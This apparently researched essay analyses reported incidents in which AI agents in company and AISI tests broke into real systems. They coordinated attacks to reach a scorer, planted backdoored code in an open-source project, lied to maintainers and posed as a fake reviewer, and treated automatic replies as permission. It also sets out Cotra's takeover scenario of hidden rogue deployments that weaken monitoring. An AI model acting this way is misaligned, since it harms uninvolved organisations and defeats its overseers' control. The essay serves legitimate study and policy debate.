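Wijk and colleagues used an AI system to label the reasons that 100 agents gave in their written reasoning when they joined the attack during its busiest hour. Most agents gave more than one reason.

| Reason | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
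| Obtaining credentials or shared resources | 66 |
| Carrying out an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

About 60% of the agents attacked mainly because of the scorer, and about 30% mainly because of solutions or earlier records. OpenAI instead describes the agents as looking for solutions online. METR and Redwood told Forlini that the agents could already produce the answer to any task by the time they attacked, which makes stealing answers an unlikely main motive. The two accounts differ less than they seem to, because records of earlier attempts could help with either aim. The investigators also had no time to carefully check the labels behind the percentages.

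Agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, so it was not a mistake in Shah and colleagues' sense. One agent noted this, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Agents may also have treated each other's messages like instructions. OpenAI had trained its models to work together through an official tool, and believes they carried the habit over to the message board. The effect resembles prompt injection, except that no outside attacker wrote the messages.

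A few agents held back. One described the others' uploads as malicious and stayed out of the attack. Another kept using stolen credentials but chose not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines because of the ethical risk. A third wanted to email the owner of a private dataset through a hijacked system and asked the board for consent. Another agent vetoed the plan as social engineering (tricking people into giving access), and the email was never sent. Wijk and colleagues found that such concerns rarely changed what agents did.

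No agent tried to tell a person what was happening. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered it. Some wrote that reporting wasn't their task, and others that they had no way to do it. OpenAI could easily test the second explanation by giving agents a tool for reporting problems and seeing whether they use it.

Ordinary users' agents might have behaved much better. OpenAI reran the test with the harness and standing instructions from its public products, and found that the models' propensity to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. Its automatic reviewer would also have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs it checked. These preliminary results come from the company's own tests. They are reassuring about its public products, but less so about AI companies' internal tests, where developers often turn such safeguards off deliberately.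 If agents can share discoveries, the danger may also fall by less than the average propensity does, because a group may need only one member to find a way in.

### How far the evidence goes

The outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. On the first two visits, they had transcripts covering only about 30% of the messages about the attack, by OpenAI's estimate. On the third, they received a fuller set of about 1,300 transcripts, which they believe covers over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

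That was far too much for three people to read, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents made errors and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, and Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that it misled them. They could not question the research model because OpenAI had cut off access to it.

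OpenAI also chose the period the investigation covered and could remove any non-public information from the report. The investigators say they disclosed any removal that mattered to their conclusions. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 of free computing credits. They admit that they did not want to discourage other companies from inviting outside investigators, and that this influenced some decisions about the text, but they stand by their conclusions. They were not asked how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Forlini points out that OpenAI's own report leaves out the exact prompt the company gave the agents.

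These limits affect some findings more than others. There is little doubt about what happened, because Hugging Face discovered the break-in independently and the stolen credentials match those that OpenAI later found. The agents' motives are less certain, because the evidence for them is written reasoning that an AI system selected and summarised.

### Cotra's warning

Soon after the report, Cotra published her own interpretation, which she said did not represent METR. She called the incident a major warning shot, and possibly the last one people will get. Before the investigation, she had assumed that a few agents had separately escaped and gone looking for answers. Six months earlier, the typical known case of cheating was a single agent editing a test or opening an answer file. Compared with that, she wrote, the Hugging Face attack felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover.

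The takeover Cotra envisions would begin inside an AI company. Agents would set up a hidden rogue deployment, which she thinks they will probably be capable of within six months. They would then weaken the company's monitoring and draw newer, more capable models into the group. As the company handed more of its work to AI, the group would gain control of how future systems are built. If governments and armed forces had come to depend on those systems by then, the group could seize power over them too. Cotra concedes that the agents in July made little effort to hide from people. She believes they could easily have hidden if they had been trying to fool human investigators instead of a scorer, and that a later group might leave much less evidence.

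One reader listed ways AI might take power, including robots, biological weapons and nuclear threats, and doubted that most of them would be available within six months. Another answered that Cotra's six months apply only to the hidden deployment and not to the takeover, as she also writes in her expanded text. Others asked why OpenAI hadn't used isolated computers, or whether "rogue" was the right word for systems trying very hard to finish a task.

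Cotra's "more than halfway" is an impression, since nobody can measure the distance to a takeover, but it carries some weight because she had studied the evidence closely. The case supports her first step best. A large group of agents worked together for days before the company understood what they were doing, and agents running on another model later used what they had left behind.

There is less support for the later steps. The agents depended on runs that OpenAI had started, and the attack faded when many of those runs ended. OpenAI reports stolen credentials, data and code, but describes no case in which a model's weights left its systems. Without copies elsewhere, the agents could not continue once the company shut them down. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had stopped all work with the research model's family, but six days later it found another version still running.

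## How often agents overstep when real systems are within reach

The attack on Hugging Face shows that agents can overstep on a large scale, but a single case can't show how often they do. Estimating that also requires counting the runs in which nothing went wrong. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) came closest to such a count in July 2026, when it reviewed 122 runs of a hacking exercise in which agents could use the open internet.

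### 122 runs with the internet on

AISI was comparing two simulated company networks and tried seven models on them. Each agent had to break into a network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), virtual machines separated the agents from the institute's own systems, but the agents had internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. AISI also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. OpenAI (2026), whose GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the models, says the instructions listed the networks that agents were allowed to attack and named several systems as off limits, but did not explain what agents could do on the internet.

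AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs, all between 25 and 28 July. Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to selected customers for cybersecurity work, took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

Most of the serious actions came from one Mythos 5 agent. It searched the internet for anything connected with the exercise and found an unrelated public software project whose name happened to match a word from the simulated company's theme. According to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026), the agent planned to add malicious code to the project, wait for a machine in the exercise to install the update, and then take control of that machine. This is called a supply-chain attack because it reaches its target through software the target trusts.

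The agent submitted a genuine bug fix with the malicious code hidden inside. When a bystander warned publicly that the code was malicious, the agent denied it, rewrote the record of its changes and used a second account to pose as a reviewer who had found nothing wrong. It also sent the project's developers messages under false names. After 34 hours, the agent had not succeeded, because the project's maintainer refused the code.

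AISI found no resulting harm, but warns that it was sometimes only narrowly avoided. A diagram from the institute's technical report, reproduced in Willison (2026), shows that another suspicious user ran some of the code in an isolated environment, and that the agent briefly had access to that environment. Review by a maintainer, one of the oldest safeguards in shared software, worked here against an agent that was lying, but it depended on people paying attention. AISI's own alarm went off only on 28 July, when general security monitoring detected traffic through an anonymity network. Staff then stopped every run within about an hour.

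Agents overstepped in 10 of 122 runs, or 8.2%. With so few runs, the 95% confidence interval extends from about 4.5% to 14.4%. But the figure pools seven models that behaved very differently. AISI gives the number of runs for Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and subtraction gives the rest:

| Model | Runs | Runs with an unsanctioned action | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 11% to 35% |
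| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.5% to 15% |
| The other five together | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8% |

The pooled rate depends on how many runs AISI gave each model. Without Mythos 5, it would have been 1 of 79 runs, or 1.3%. If every run had used Mythos 5, about 26 of the 122 would probably have included an unsanctioned action.

The rates in the table are still not a fair comparison of the models. The Hacker News notes that AISI has not shown that it tested Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol under the same conditions. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed, which gave it more reason to try one that wasn't permitted. The faulty prompt can't explain all the unsanctioned actions, because AISI also saw them in runs where the agent had the instructions it needed.

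The intervals are also too narrow because they assume that the runs were independent. One agent publicly left accounts and instructions for others working on the same exercise, and later agents found and used them. In the only GPT-5.6 Sol run that AISI counted, the agent used a login token left by another company's agent. AISI might have counted no Sol runs if it had tested Sol alone.

The nine Mythos 5 runs also differ in seriousness. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (2026), four of them involved connecting attack tools on the test machine to the public internet. Only one, or 2.3% of all Mythos 5 runs (interval 0.4% to 12%), contained the long campaign against the developers.

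### Replays and simulations

An event that occurs in one run out of 43 could be a fluke. In October, AISI and Anthropic each published an attempt to find out whether it was. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that Anthropic restarted the run many times from one point in its transcript. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of the replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. So Mythos 5 usually attacked once it had got that far, but the 83% doesn't apply to new runs, which may never reach a similar point. If one in 20 did, for example, only about 4% of new runs would end in an attack.

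AISI tested whether the agent had failed to understand that its targets were real. It edited the summary of earlier work given to the model to describe the target as a real person with no connection to the exercise. The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026) reports that this did not reduce the rate of attacks. The model often went ahead even after agreeing that doing so would be harmful. At other times, it wrongly concluded that the target was simulated, but it never mistook a simulated target for a real one. Since better information didn't reduce the rate of attacks, the attack doesn't look like a mistake in Shah and colleagues' sense.

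In September, AISI also tested OpenAI's models in a full simulation, again without cyber classifiers, where a supply-chain attack could not reach anybody. GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). AISI then rewrote the instructions to state that only the listed local systems were in scope, but Astra still occasionally completed an attack on a simulated internet target.

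Astra often asked for permission first, which neither older model ever did. An automatic reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even after noting in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. Asking helps only if someone is there to refuse, and a company that leaves agents running overnight may have nobody to answer them.

Astra's 29.2% does not show that it is more dangerous than Mythos 5, at 21%, because the two figures measure different things. The September figure covers only completed attacks, whereas in July AISI counted any unsanctioned action, and no supply-chain attack succeeded then. Whether an attack is completed also depends on how easily the people in the simulation accept bad code. Three AISI results for GPT-5.6 Sol show how much the definition matters. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports the first, which comes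 from a study of cheating that AISI published a week before its own incident.

| Test | What counted | GPT-5.6 Sol's rate |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber tests, published 21 July | Attempting an out-of-scope or forbidden action to reach the goal | 12.6% |
| Exercise with live internet, July | Any unsanctioned action on the internet | 3% |
| Full simulation, September | Completing a supply-chain attack | 6.3% |

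Another weakness of simulations is that a model that notices signs of one may behave differently from a model that thinks it is dealing with real people. AISI calls this the main limitation of its September results. Agents can be good at noticing such signs. In an experiment AISI (2026) described on its blog, an agent inside a sandbox worked out the institute's name and the identity of one of its staff. A model that notices a simulation might attack more freely because it thinks nobody can get hurt, or behave better because it suspects that somebody is checking.

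### Accidents during companies' tests

AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic searched 141,006 runs of its hacking tests and found that some of its agents had been online by accident. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes three incidents in which Claude broke into real organisations' systems. Anthropic (2026) added a fourth in September.

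In all four cases, Claude was working on exercises from an outside supplier, Irregular. The prompts said it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the internet open. The prompts also did not specify which systems Claude was allowed to attack. On 4 August, OpenAI reported a similar case from Irregular's tests.

| Model | What it did | Who noticed | Known effects |
|---|---|---|---|
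| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | Attacked outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic, seven months later | Unauthorised access |
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target | Anthropic, in its July search | Copied user data in bulk and deleted records |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package in a public software registry | The registry removed the package after about an hour; Anthropic later found the run | 15 systems ran the code, and Claude entered a security company's database with stolen credentials |
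| Internal Anthropic research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Anthropic, in its July search | Unauthorised access, until the model concluded that the target was real |
| OpenAI model | Attacked a real website that had the same name as its fictional target | Irregular | Access to the site's own data |

The two victims that Anthropic had contacted by 30 July had not noticed anything. Claude had used basic methods, such as guessing weak passwords, so ordinary security could have stopped much of what it did. All five cases came from one supplier's test environments, so they are not independent and are only weak evidence that such misconfigurations are common. But they show that one supplier's errors can put models from two companies online.

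Anthropic changed its explanation of the incidents between July and September. In its first post, it called them closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models, because Claude kept writing that its surroundings were simulated. Researchers then showed single outputs from the Mythos 5 run to fresh copies of the model, without the rest of the transcript, and the copies were much more likely to recognise a real system. When the researchers edited the transcript to make it clearer that the internet was real, Mythos 5 acknowledged more often that it might do harm, but its actions barely changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

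Anthropic now attributes the behaviour to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. It admits that it relied too heavily on what Claude wrote about its own beliefs. In the July post, Anthropic had also found some encouragement in the research model, the newest of the three, which stopped its attack by itself. When researchers reran that model from earlier points in its transcript, it usually continued the attack. The good outcome may have been luck, which is a reason not to judge a model's propensity from one run, good or bad.

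Anthropic considers these the most severe cases of such behaviour it had seen in its models, but not a new kind of misalignment. It had found similar but milder reasoning in earlier tests, and in all four incidents Claude was still trying to solve the exercise. This is better evidence that the risk is larger than that it is a new kind of risk. Anthropic saw no coordination between agents and no attempt to hide evidence in its four cases. AISI saw both from Mythos 5 that same summer, so behaviour can be milder in one set of tests than in another.

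When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 case in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic calls the newer models' rate concerning. They took such actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which was true this time, so it is unclear whether they would stop if the systems were real.

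Other organisations learned that agents had been on their systems only when OpenAI told them. According to CNA's *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity*, a Reuters report from 1 October, OpenAI began reviewing roughly 50 petabytes of data after the Hugging Face attack. Zahn reports in *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents* that OpenAI had sent the notices by 26 September, that they concerned training and testing, and that four recipients were Australian government bodies.

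The most prominent Australian case involved Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. According to Help Net Security, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese confirmed in late September that an OpenAI agent had broken into Medicare's statistics portal and accessed public and non-public files.

TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) quotes OpenAI's term for what prompted the notices, "misaligned agent activity", which does not always mean a break-in. The company explained that in some cases models had used the internet in unintended ways, or had lacked restrictions that in hindsight they should have had. It still considers the Hugging Face attack the worst case it has found. The number of cases may grow, since OpenAI expected the review to take months.

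The Indian Express reports that Meta, Google and the Chinese company Moonshot AI have also disclosed undesired behaviour by agents, so the problem is not confined to Anthropic and OpenAI. These disclosures don't show whose agents overstep most, because a company that searches millions of transcripts and publishes what it finds will look worse than one that doesn't search.

### Would this happen in public products?

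Nearly all the agents in these cases were doing hacking exercises with the filters off. Willison finds it "entirely unsurprising" that agents attacked real targets in AISI's exercise, given that the filters were off and the agents had an open internet connection. On this view, these cases are little guide to how an agent will behave when a customer asks it to tidy a spreadsheet.

Good evidence supports part of this objection. Anthropic found that the cyber classifiers in Claude Fable 5, which it sells more widely, would have blocked its three main incidents. A separate filter for dangerous autonomous actions, used in its coding product, would have blocked two of them. OpenAI's rerun of the Hugging Face test with the settings of its public products also supports the objection. AISI has seen no clear sign of similar activity outside tests. The 21% rate for Mythos 5 is therefore not an estimate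 of what ordinary customers should expect.

However, a filter can block an action without making the model less likely to attempt it. Cyber classifiers look for hacking, so they are of little use when an agent does damage with a valid password and an ordinary command. The shop's agent, for example, deleted 30 genuine orders without hacking anything. Monitors that read an agent's reasoning cover more kinds of harm, but one type that Anthropic tried would have missed the Mythos 5 case because it also treated the model's claims about a simulation as true.

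The filters also protect nobody while they are off. The organisations that received OpenAI's notices were not part of any test, so it makes little difference to them that the public version of the model would have behaved better.

As for the hacking tasks, agents have overstepped in other kinds of work as well:

- In June, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected more cheating than from any other public model it had tested in the same harness.
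- The OpenAI agent that used a stranger's exposed Hugging Face credential in May was only looking for a missing file.
- In a simulated business, Claude Fable 5 found reasons to take part in price-fixing, although it had earlier described the practice as unethical.

These examples show that agents' tendency to put the task before the rules extends beyond hacking. They are weaker evidence of danger to the public, since cheating on a test or fixing prices in a simulation doesn't hurt anyone outside the exercise. They also come from tests and training, not from customers' everyday use.

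The kind of work can change which model looks safer. Astra completed far more supply-chain attacks than GPT-5.6 Sol in AISI's simulation. Yet in realistic browsing and office work, OpenAI found Astra significantly less likely than Sol to make unauthorised transactions, lose data or get around controls. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a blog post by the security company Socket, objects that OpenAI's launch announcement left out the independent findings that made Astra look worse. Both sets of results could be correct. A business that wants an agent for office work should give more weight to the office tests, although independent tests would be better than ones run by OpenAI, which sells the model.

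Testers can also reduce the danger by disconnecting tests from the internet. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* describes a later AISI test that ran entirely offline. Both Astra models completed it in every uninterrupted run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did, so AISI could still tell strong models from weak ones without the internet. Another setup error gave the models more access inside the simulated network than AISI had intended, but this time the error affected only the test.

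### The missing denominators

The rate of overstepping can vary enormously depending on which runs researchers count. AISI's figure is one in 12. Anthropic's first search found break-ins in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. Its wider search confirmed seven such runs among 481 million transcripts, or about one in 69 million.

These numbers are compatible. Most of the 481 million transcripts had nothing to do with hacking real or simulated targets, and many were only fragments of larger jobs. Even the 141,006 were runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access, and Anthropic does not say how often it did. AISI knew that all its agents had access. It also counted attempts, while Anthropic counted successful break-ins. By Anthropic's standard, AISI's 122 runs would contain at most one case, the brief access to a suspicious user's isolated environment.

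The rate of overstepping per run also depends on how long the runs are, and Anthropic's seven runs each involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work. A rate per hour, or per action that affects an outside system, would be easier to compare between tests and ordinary work.

OpenAI's notices don't include the total number of runs. A hundred affected organisations could be the result of a few thousand runs with internet access or of many millions, and the rate of overstepping would be very different in each case. For public products, none of these disclosures includes the number of jobs in which agents had live access or the share in which they exceeded their permissions. Without those figures, nobody can tell whether agents overstep more often than employees or contractors with the same access.

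The counts of incidents are probably too low as well. Anthropic's first search missed a set of transcripts of runs with internet access, including those of the fourth incident. By August, AISI had scanned about 40,000 transcripts of its own earlier tests, according to iTnews. A published count of how many of those runs included unsanctioned actions, broken down by model, run length and internet access, would be much better evidence of how often agents overstep than the 122 runs from July.

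## The objection that software with live access is an old danger

Even an exact count of how often agents overstep would not show that the danger is new. Software with access to live systems did damage decades before anyone connected a language model to a tool. In 1988, a student's program spread through the early internet overnight, and in 2012 a fault in a trading program cost its owner more than $460 million in 45 minutes. These programs were not intelligent, but they did harm faster than people could stop them.

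### The Morris worm

Robert Tappan Morris, a 23-year-old graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm on 2 November 1988, a program that copies itself from one computer to another without anyone having to open a file. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026), an essay that compares the episode with the attack on Hugging Face, Morris only wanted to measure the size of the network. A bug in his code let the worm overload the machines it reached.

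*Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989), a report by the US Congress's audit office, the GAO, describes how the worm got into computers. The worm exploited flaws in two common programs, guessed passwords, and used a feature called trusted hosts, which lets people move between certain computers without a password. The first reports came at 9 p.m. Eastern time, and by early the next morning the worm was running on thousands of machines.

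Press reports put the number of infected computers at about 6,000, a tenth of the roughly 60,000 then on the internet. This well-known figure is shaky, because it reportedly began as an estimate that a tenth of the machines at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had the worm, which somebody then applied to the whole network. A Harvard researcher who questioned users over the internet estimated that 1,000 to 3,000 computers were infected, at a cost of $100,000 to $10 million.

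University programmers analyzed the worm and published fixes within about a day, and most sites had removed it by the evening of 4 November. Many sites had disconnected from the internet, which kept the worm out but also made it harder to get the fixes. The worm destroyed no files, although experts told GAO that a few changes to its code could have made it do so.

Much of the argument for a new category of risk already applies to the Morris worm. No one approved its steps, it did harm that nobody wanted, and it spread partly through permissions that people had set up for convenience. The main difference is that Morris had chosen all its methods in advance.

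### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the SEC, the US securities regulator, describes how Knight's system failed. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

Knight used a program called a router to split each customer's order into smaller ones and send them to the exchanges. The router still contained a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The function used a counter to determine when to stop sending orders, but in 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't test whether the function still worked. In July 2012, Knight prepared new code that reused the flag that had activated the old function. A technician copied the new code to only seven of the eight servers, and nobody checked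 the work.

When the market opened on 1 August, orders carrying the switch activated the old function on the eighth server. Without its counter, the function kept trading after the market had filled the customers' orders. In 45 minutes it turned 212 orders into about 4 million trades. Knight was left with about $6.65 billion of unwanted positions and lost over $460 million on them.

Staff made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which activated the old function there too. Between 8:01 and 9:30 that morning, Knight's system had sent 97 emails that named the old function, but nobody had acted on them.

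Simple precautions could have prevented or limited the damage. The SEC found that a second check of the installation could have prevented the episode. The unwanted shares went into an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could stop the trading. At the morning's average pace, the account would have reached the limit in about a second.

The SEC already had a rule requiring brokers with direct access to the market to control the risks of that access. The SEC penalised Knight for breaking this rule and did not have to show that anyone intended the trades. So by 2012 at least one regulator was treating live access as a hazard in itself, whatever software had it.

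Knight had an earlier, smaller accident in October 2011, when it left test data in a live trading system and lost nearly $7.5 million. It repaired that fault but didn't look more broadly for similar ones. OpenAI did much the same in July 2026, when it repaired its package server and resumed its hacking tests.

### Normal accidents

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the sociologist Charles Perrow developed a general theory of such failures. He argued that systems that combine complex interaction with tight coupling will eventually have serious accidents, however well people run them.

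In a system with complex interactions, parts affect each other in ways that the designers did not plan and the operators cannot easily see, often because one part does several jobs. In a tightly coupled system, each step follows quickly from the last, which leaves little time to pause, improvise or isolate a fault. A university is complex but loosely coupled. A mistake over exam dates may confuse everyone, but there is time to fix it. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple, and engineers know what will happen if it breaks.

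A nuclear reactor has both properties. At Three Mile Island, a valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, while a light in the control room suggested that it had closed. The operators relied on their readings and cut back the emergency water that the reactor needed.

Knight's router fits the theory well. The reused switch linked two pieces of code written years apart, and at 1,500 trades a second nobody had time to work out what was happening.

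The Foundation for American Innovation applies Perrow's theory to OpenAI's agents but reaches a different conclusion. Perrow wanted people to consider redesigning or abandoning the most dangerous technologies, while the Foundation argues that society can decide that accidents cost less than a redesign, and can learn from them. It cites the response to the Morris worm, after which Carnegie Mellon University hosted a Computer Emergency Response Team that began with four part-time workers. A wider network of such teams took about 15 years to build, and the Foundation wants similar arrangements for agents much sooner. It fears that banning whole categories of experiment would hold back progress without making anyone safer.

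Perrow's theory explains only part of what happened at OpenAI. Complex interaction explains how a server meant for downloading software also became a message board and a way out of the sandbox. But the system was not tightly coupled in the weeks before the attack. OpenAI's responders had found the message board two weeks before the break-in, and the company could have stopped the test at any time. Better management could have prevented the break-in, so it was not a normal accident in Perrow's sense, which is one that good management can't prevent.

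The Foundation's optimism also depends on accidents staying small. It describes the Morris worm as "cheap", which is why people could tolerate learning from it. An accident that permanently disabled a hospital network would also teach useful lessons, but few people would accept that much harm to learn them.

### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor have produced the most developed theory of AI based on precedents like these. In a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades while people stayed in charge. They argue that debates about danger focus too much on a system's intelligence and too little on its power, meaning its ability to change its surroundings.

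When the owner gives the shop's agent the database password, the model becomes no more capable, but it gains the power to delete her orders. Narayanan and Kapoor describe the fear of losing control as a chain in which growing capability leads to growing power, which leads to loss of control. Researchers who worry about superintelligence mostly doubt that people can keep very capable systems from becoming powerful, so they try to make powerful systems safe by giving them the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor expect capability to keep increasing, but they would intervene earlier in the chain by limiting the power that capable systems get.

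Most of Narayanan and Kapoor's methods come from ordinary engineering. The principle of least privilege gives a program or person only the access the current task requires. Circuit breakers stop a system automatically when it crosses a safety threshold, as regulators required of stock markets after a sudden crash in 2010. Designers can also make actions reversible. Narayanan and Kapoor don't recommend human approval of every action, because they expect people would either approve everything without looking or lose business to competitors who skip the approvals.

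On this view, permissions are the main thing to govern. Narayanan and Kapoor share that premise with many of their opponents. Bengio and colleagues, who fear a permanent loss of control, treat the actions open to a system as one of the three things that make it dangerous. Both sides would agree that an agent should not have the password to a power grid. They disagree about whether companies will keep such passwords from agents, and whether a capable agent could get one anyway.

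Narayanan and Kapoor are optimistic because they think organisations give software more responsibility only after it has proved reliable in less important work. They imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before they gave it control of a factory. They also think the market rewards caution, and cite self-driving cars. Cruise took more risks than Waymo, had worse safety results and lost its licence, which in their view was a large part of why it fell behind.

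OpenAI's conduct in 2026 is evidence against that expectation. Its agents were overstepping in May, and staff noticed, but the company neither shut down the tests nor moved them to an isolated network. The agents had a route to the outside because the testers needed to install software, not because the agents had earned the trust that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. The attack also came from a model that OpenAI had not released, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor argue in their 2025 essay that the risks of AI arise mainly when people deploy it. An agent can do damage before it reaches customers, and at that stage the gradual way businesses learn to trust a product offers no protection.

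The same essay calls catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true chance might be zero and further research could show whether it is. In early 2025, for example, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth, until further measurements settled the question. The incidents of 2026 provide similar evidence about agents. They leave little doubt that agents with access to real systems sometimes act against their developers' intentions, but they provide much less evidence about the chance of catastrophe.

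### When a new danger justifies extraordinary measures

Even if agents are a new danger, it doesn't follow that governments need unusual powers to deal with them. In May 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor published an essay with the Knight First Amendment Institute in reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who had argued that AI is abnormal enough to justify extraordinary rules. They name three features that make a government measure more extraordinary:

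- It responds to harm that people expect, instead of harm that has happened.
- It restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm.
- It bypasses the normal process of government, for example through an emergency declaration.

The more of these features a measure has, the stronger the justification it needs. Before adopting such a measure, governments should consider whether they could make society better at withstanding the harm, an approach Narayanan and Kapoor call resilience.

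Narayanan and Kapoor's example from computing is the worm. They write that the internet "created entirely new classes of attacks", and that both malware that could spread like a virus and the advantage it gave attackers were unprecedented. But governments did not respond by restricting access to computers. Over time, programmers improved browsers and operating systems, companies paid people to report flaws, and defenders used the same automatic tools as attackers to find flaws. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the transition was painful and that government action might have reduced the damage.

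Two of the leading critics of AI alarm accept that a computer program can create a new class of danger, but deny that a new danger needs a new kind of politics. This weakens the objection based on old precedents, because the 1988 worm was itself new. GAO called it the first program of its kind to spread over a network by itself.

Narayanan and Kapoor's three features also favour some rules for agents. Their essay is mostly about misuse, and its main target is a ban on releasing models that criminals could use. Such a ban would be precautionary and would burden companies for other people's crimes. By the same standard, a rule that AI companies must run hacking tests on isolated networks would need no special justification. The harm has already happened, the rule would apply to the companies whose agents caused it, and a legislature could pass it in the usual way.

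The Hugging Face attack also partly supports their case for resilience. According to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, Hugging Face could not use OpenAI's or Anthropic's leading models to defend itself, because the US government had made the companies limit their models' hacking abilities before release. It used Chinese models instead. A restriction meant to hinder attackers therefore hindered a defender, while OpenAI ran its own tests with the safeguards off.

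Narayanan and Kapoor have since adjusted their position, and now treat safety less as a natural result of how businesses adopt technology and more as something that requires investment. Their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, published *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* in September 2026. They agree with security specialists that OpenAI took inadequate precautions and that known methods would have prevented the attack, and they want companies to be liable for what their agents do. But they reject the idea that controlling agents is just a matter of applying 30-year-old security methods. They say people will keep control of more capable agents only if they invest enough in better methods, usable tools and organisations that adopt them.

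### Who is responsible for a "rogue" agent

Some critics reject any discussion of what agents chose to do. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, says what matters about the Hugging Face attack is that OpenAI neglected basic engineering practices that could have "perfectly prevented" it. In her view, it suits OpenAI for people to think that the models have autonomy or intent, because the company can then avoid responsibility while presenting its products as extremely powerful.

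Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) likewise says that calling software "rogue" unhelpfully makes it sound human. Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, argues that OpenAI had not properly restricted its agents and that commentators too readily accepted the industry's version of events. OpenAI has described the attack as a "warning shot" for itself and "for the world", according to The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control*. Such a phrase can make one company's mistake seem like a problem everyone shares.

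The wording could affect legal cases. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, list inquiries by a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission, a coalition of state attorneys general, and the attorneys general of California, Alabama, Montana and Florida. They warn that investigators who focus on the models' behaviour and neglect the managers' decisions risk helping OpenAI defend itself.

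Knight Capital shows why this is a serious concern. The SEC held the company responsible for its router's trades. It asked who had installed the code, who should have checked it and why nothing stopped the trading, and it found each answer within the company. In OpenAI's case, investigators can likewise ask who approved a shared login that could write to the package server, who advised against stopping the test in June, and who decided to resume it on 7 July.

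But evidence about how agents behave can strengthen the case against a company. In many legal systems, a dog's owner is more likely to be held liable for a bite if the dog has bitten people before, because the owner knew of the danger. OpenAI had records of agents leaving the sandbox weeks before the attack. The more clearly those records show that its agents look for ways around restrictions, the harder it is for the company to call the attack a surprise. An investigation that ignored the agents' behaviour would miss some of the best evidence of negligence.

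Khlaaf is right to reject "autonomy" if the word means that an agent can bear the blame, since nobody can fine or imprison a model. But the word can also mean that the agent chose steps no person had chosen, and the transcripts show that it did. METR uses "rogue deployment" in a similarly limited sense, which doesn't depend on whether agents have intentions of their own.

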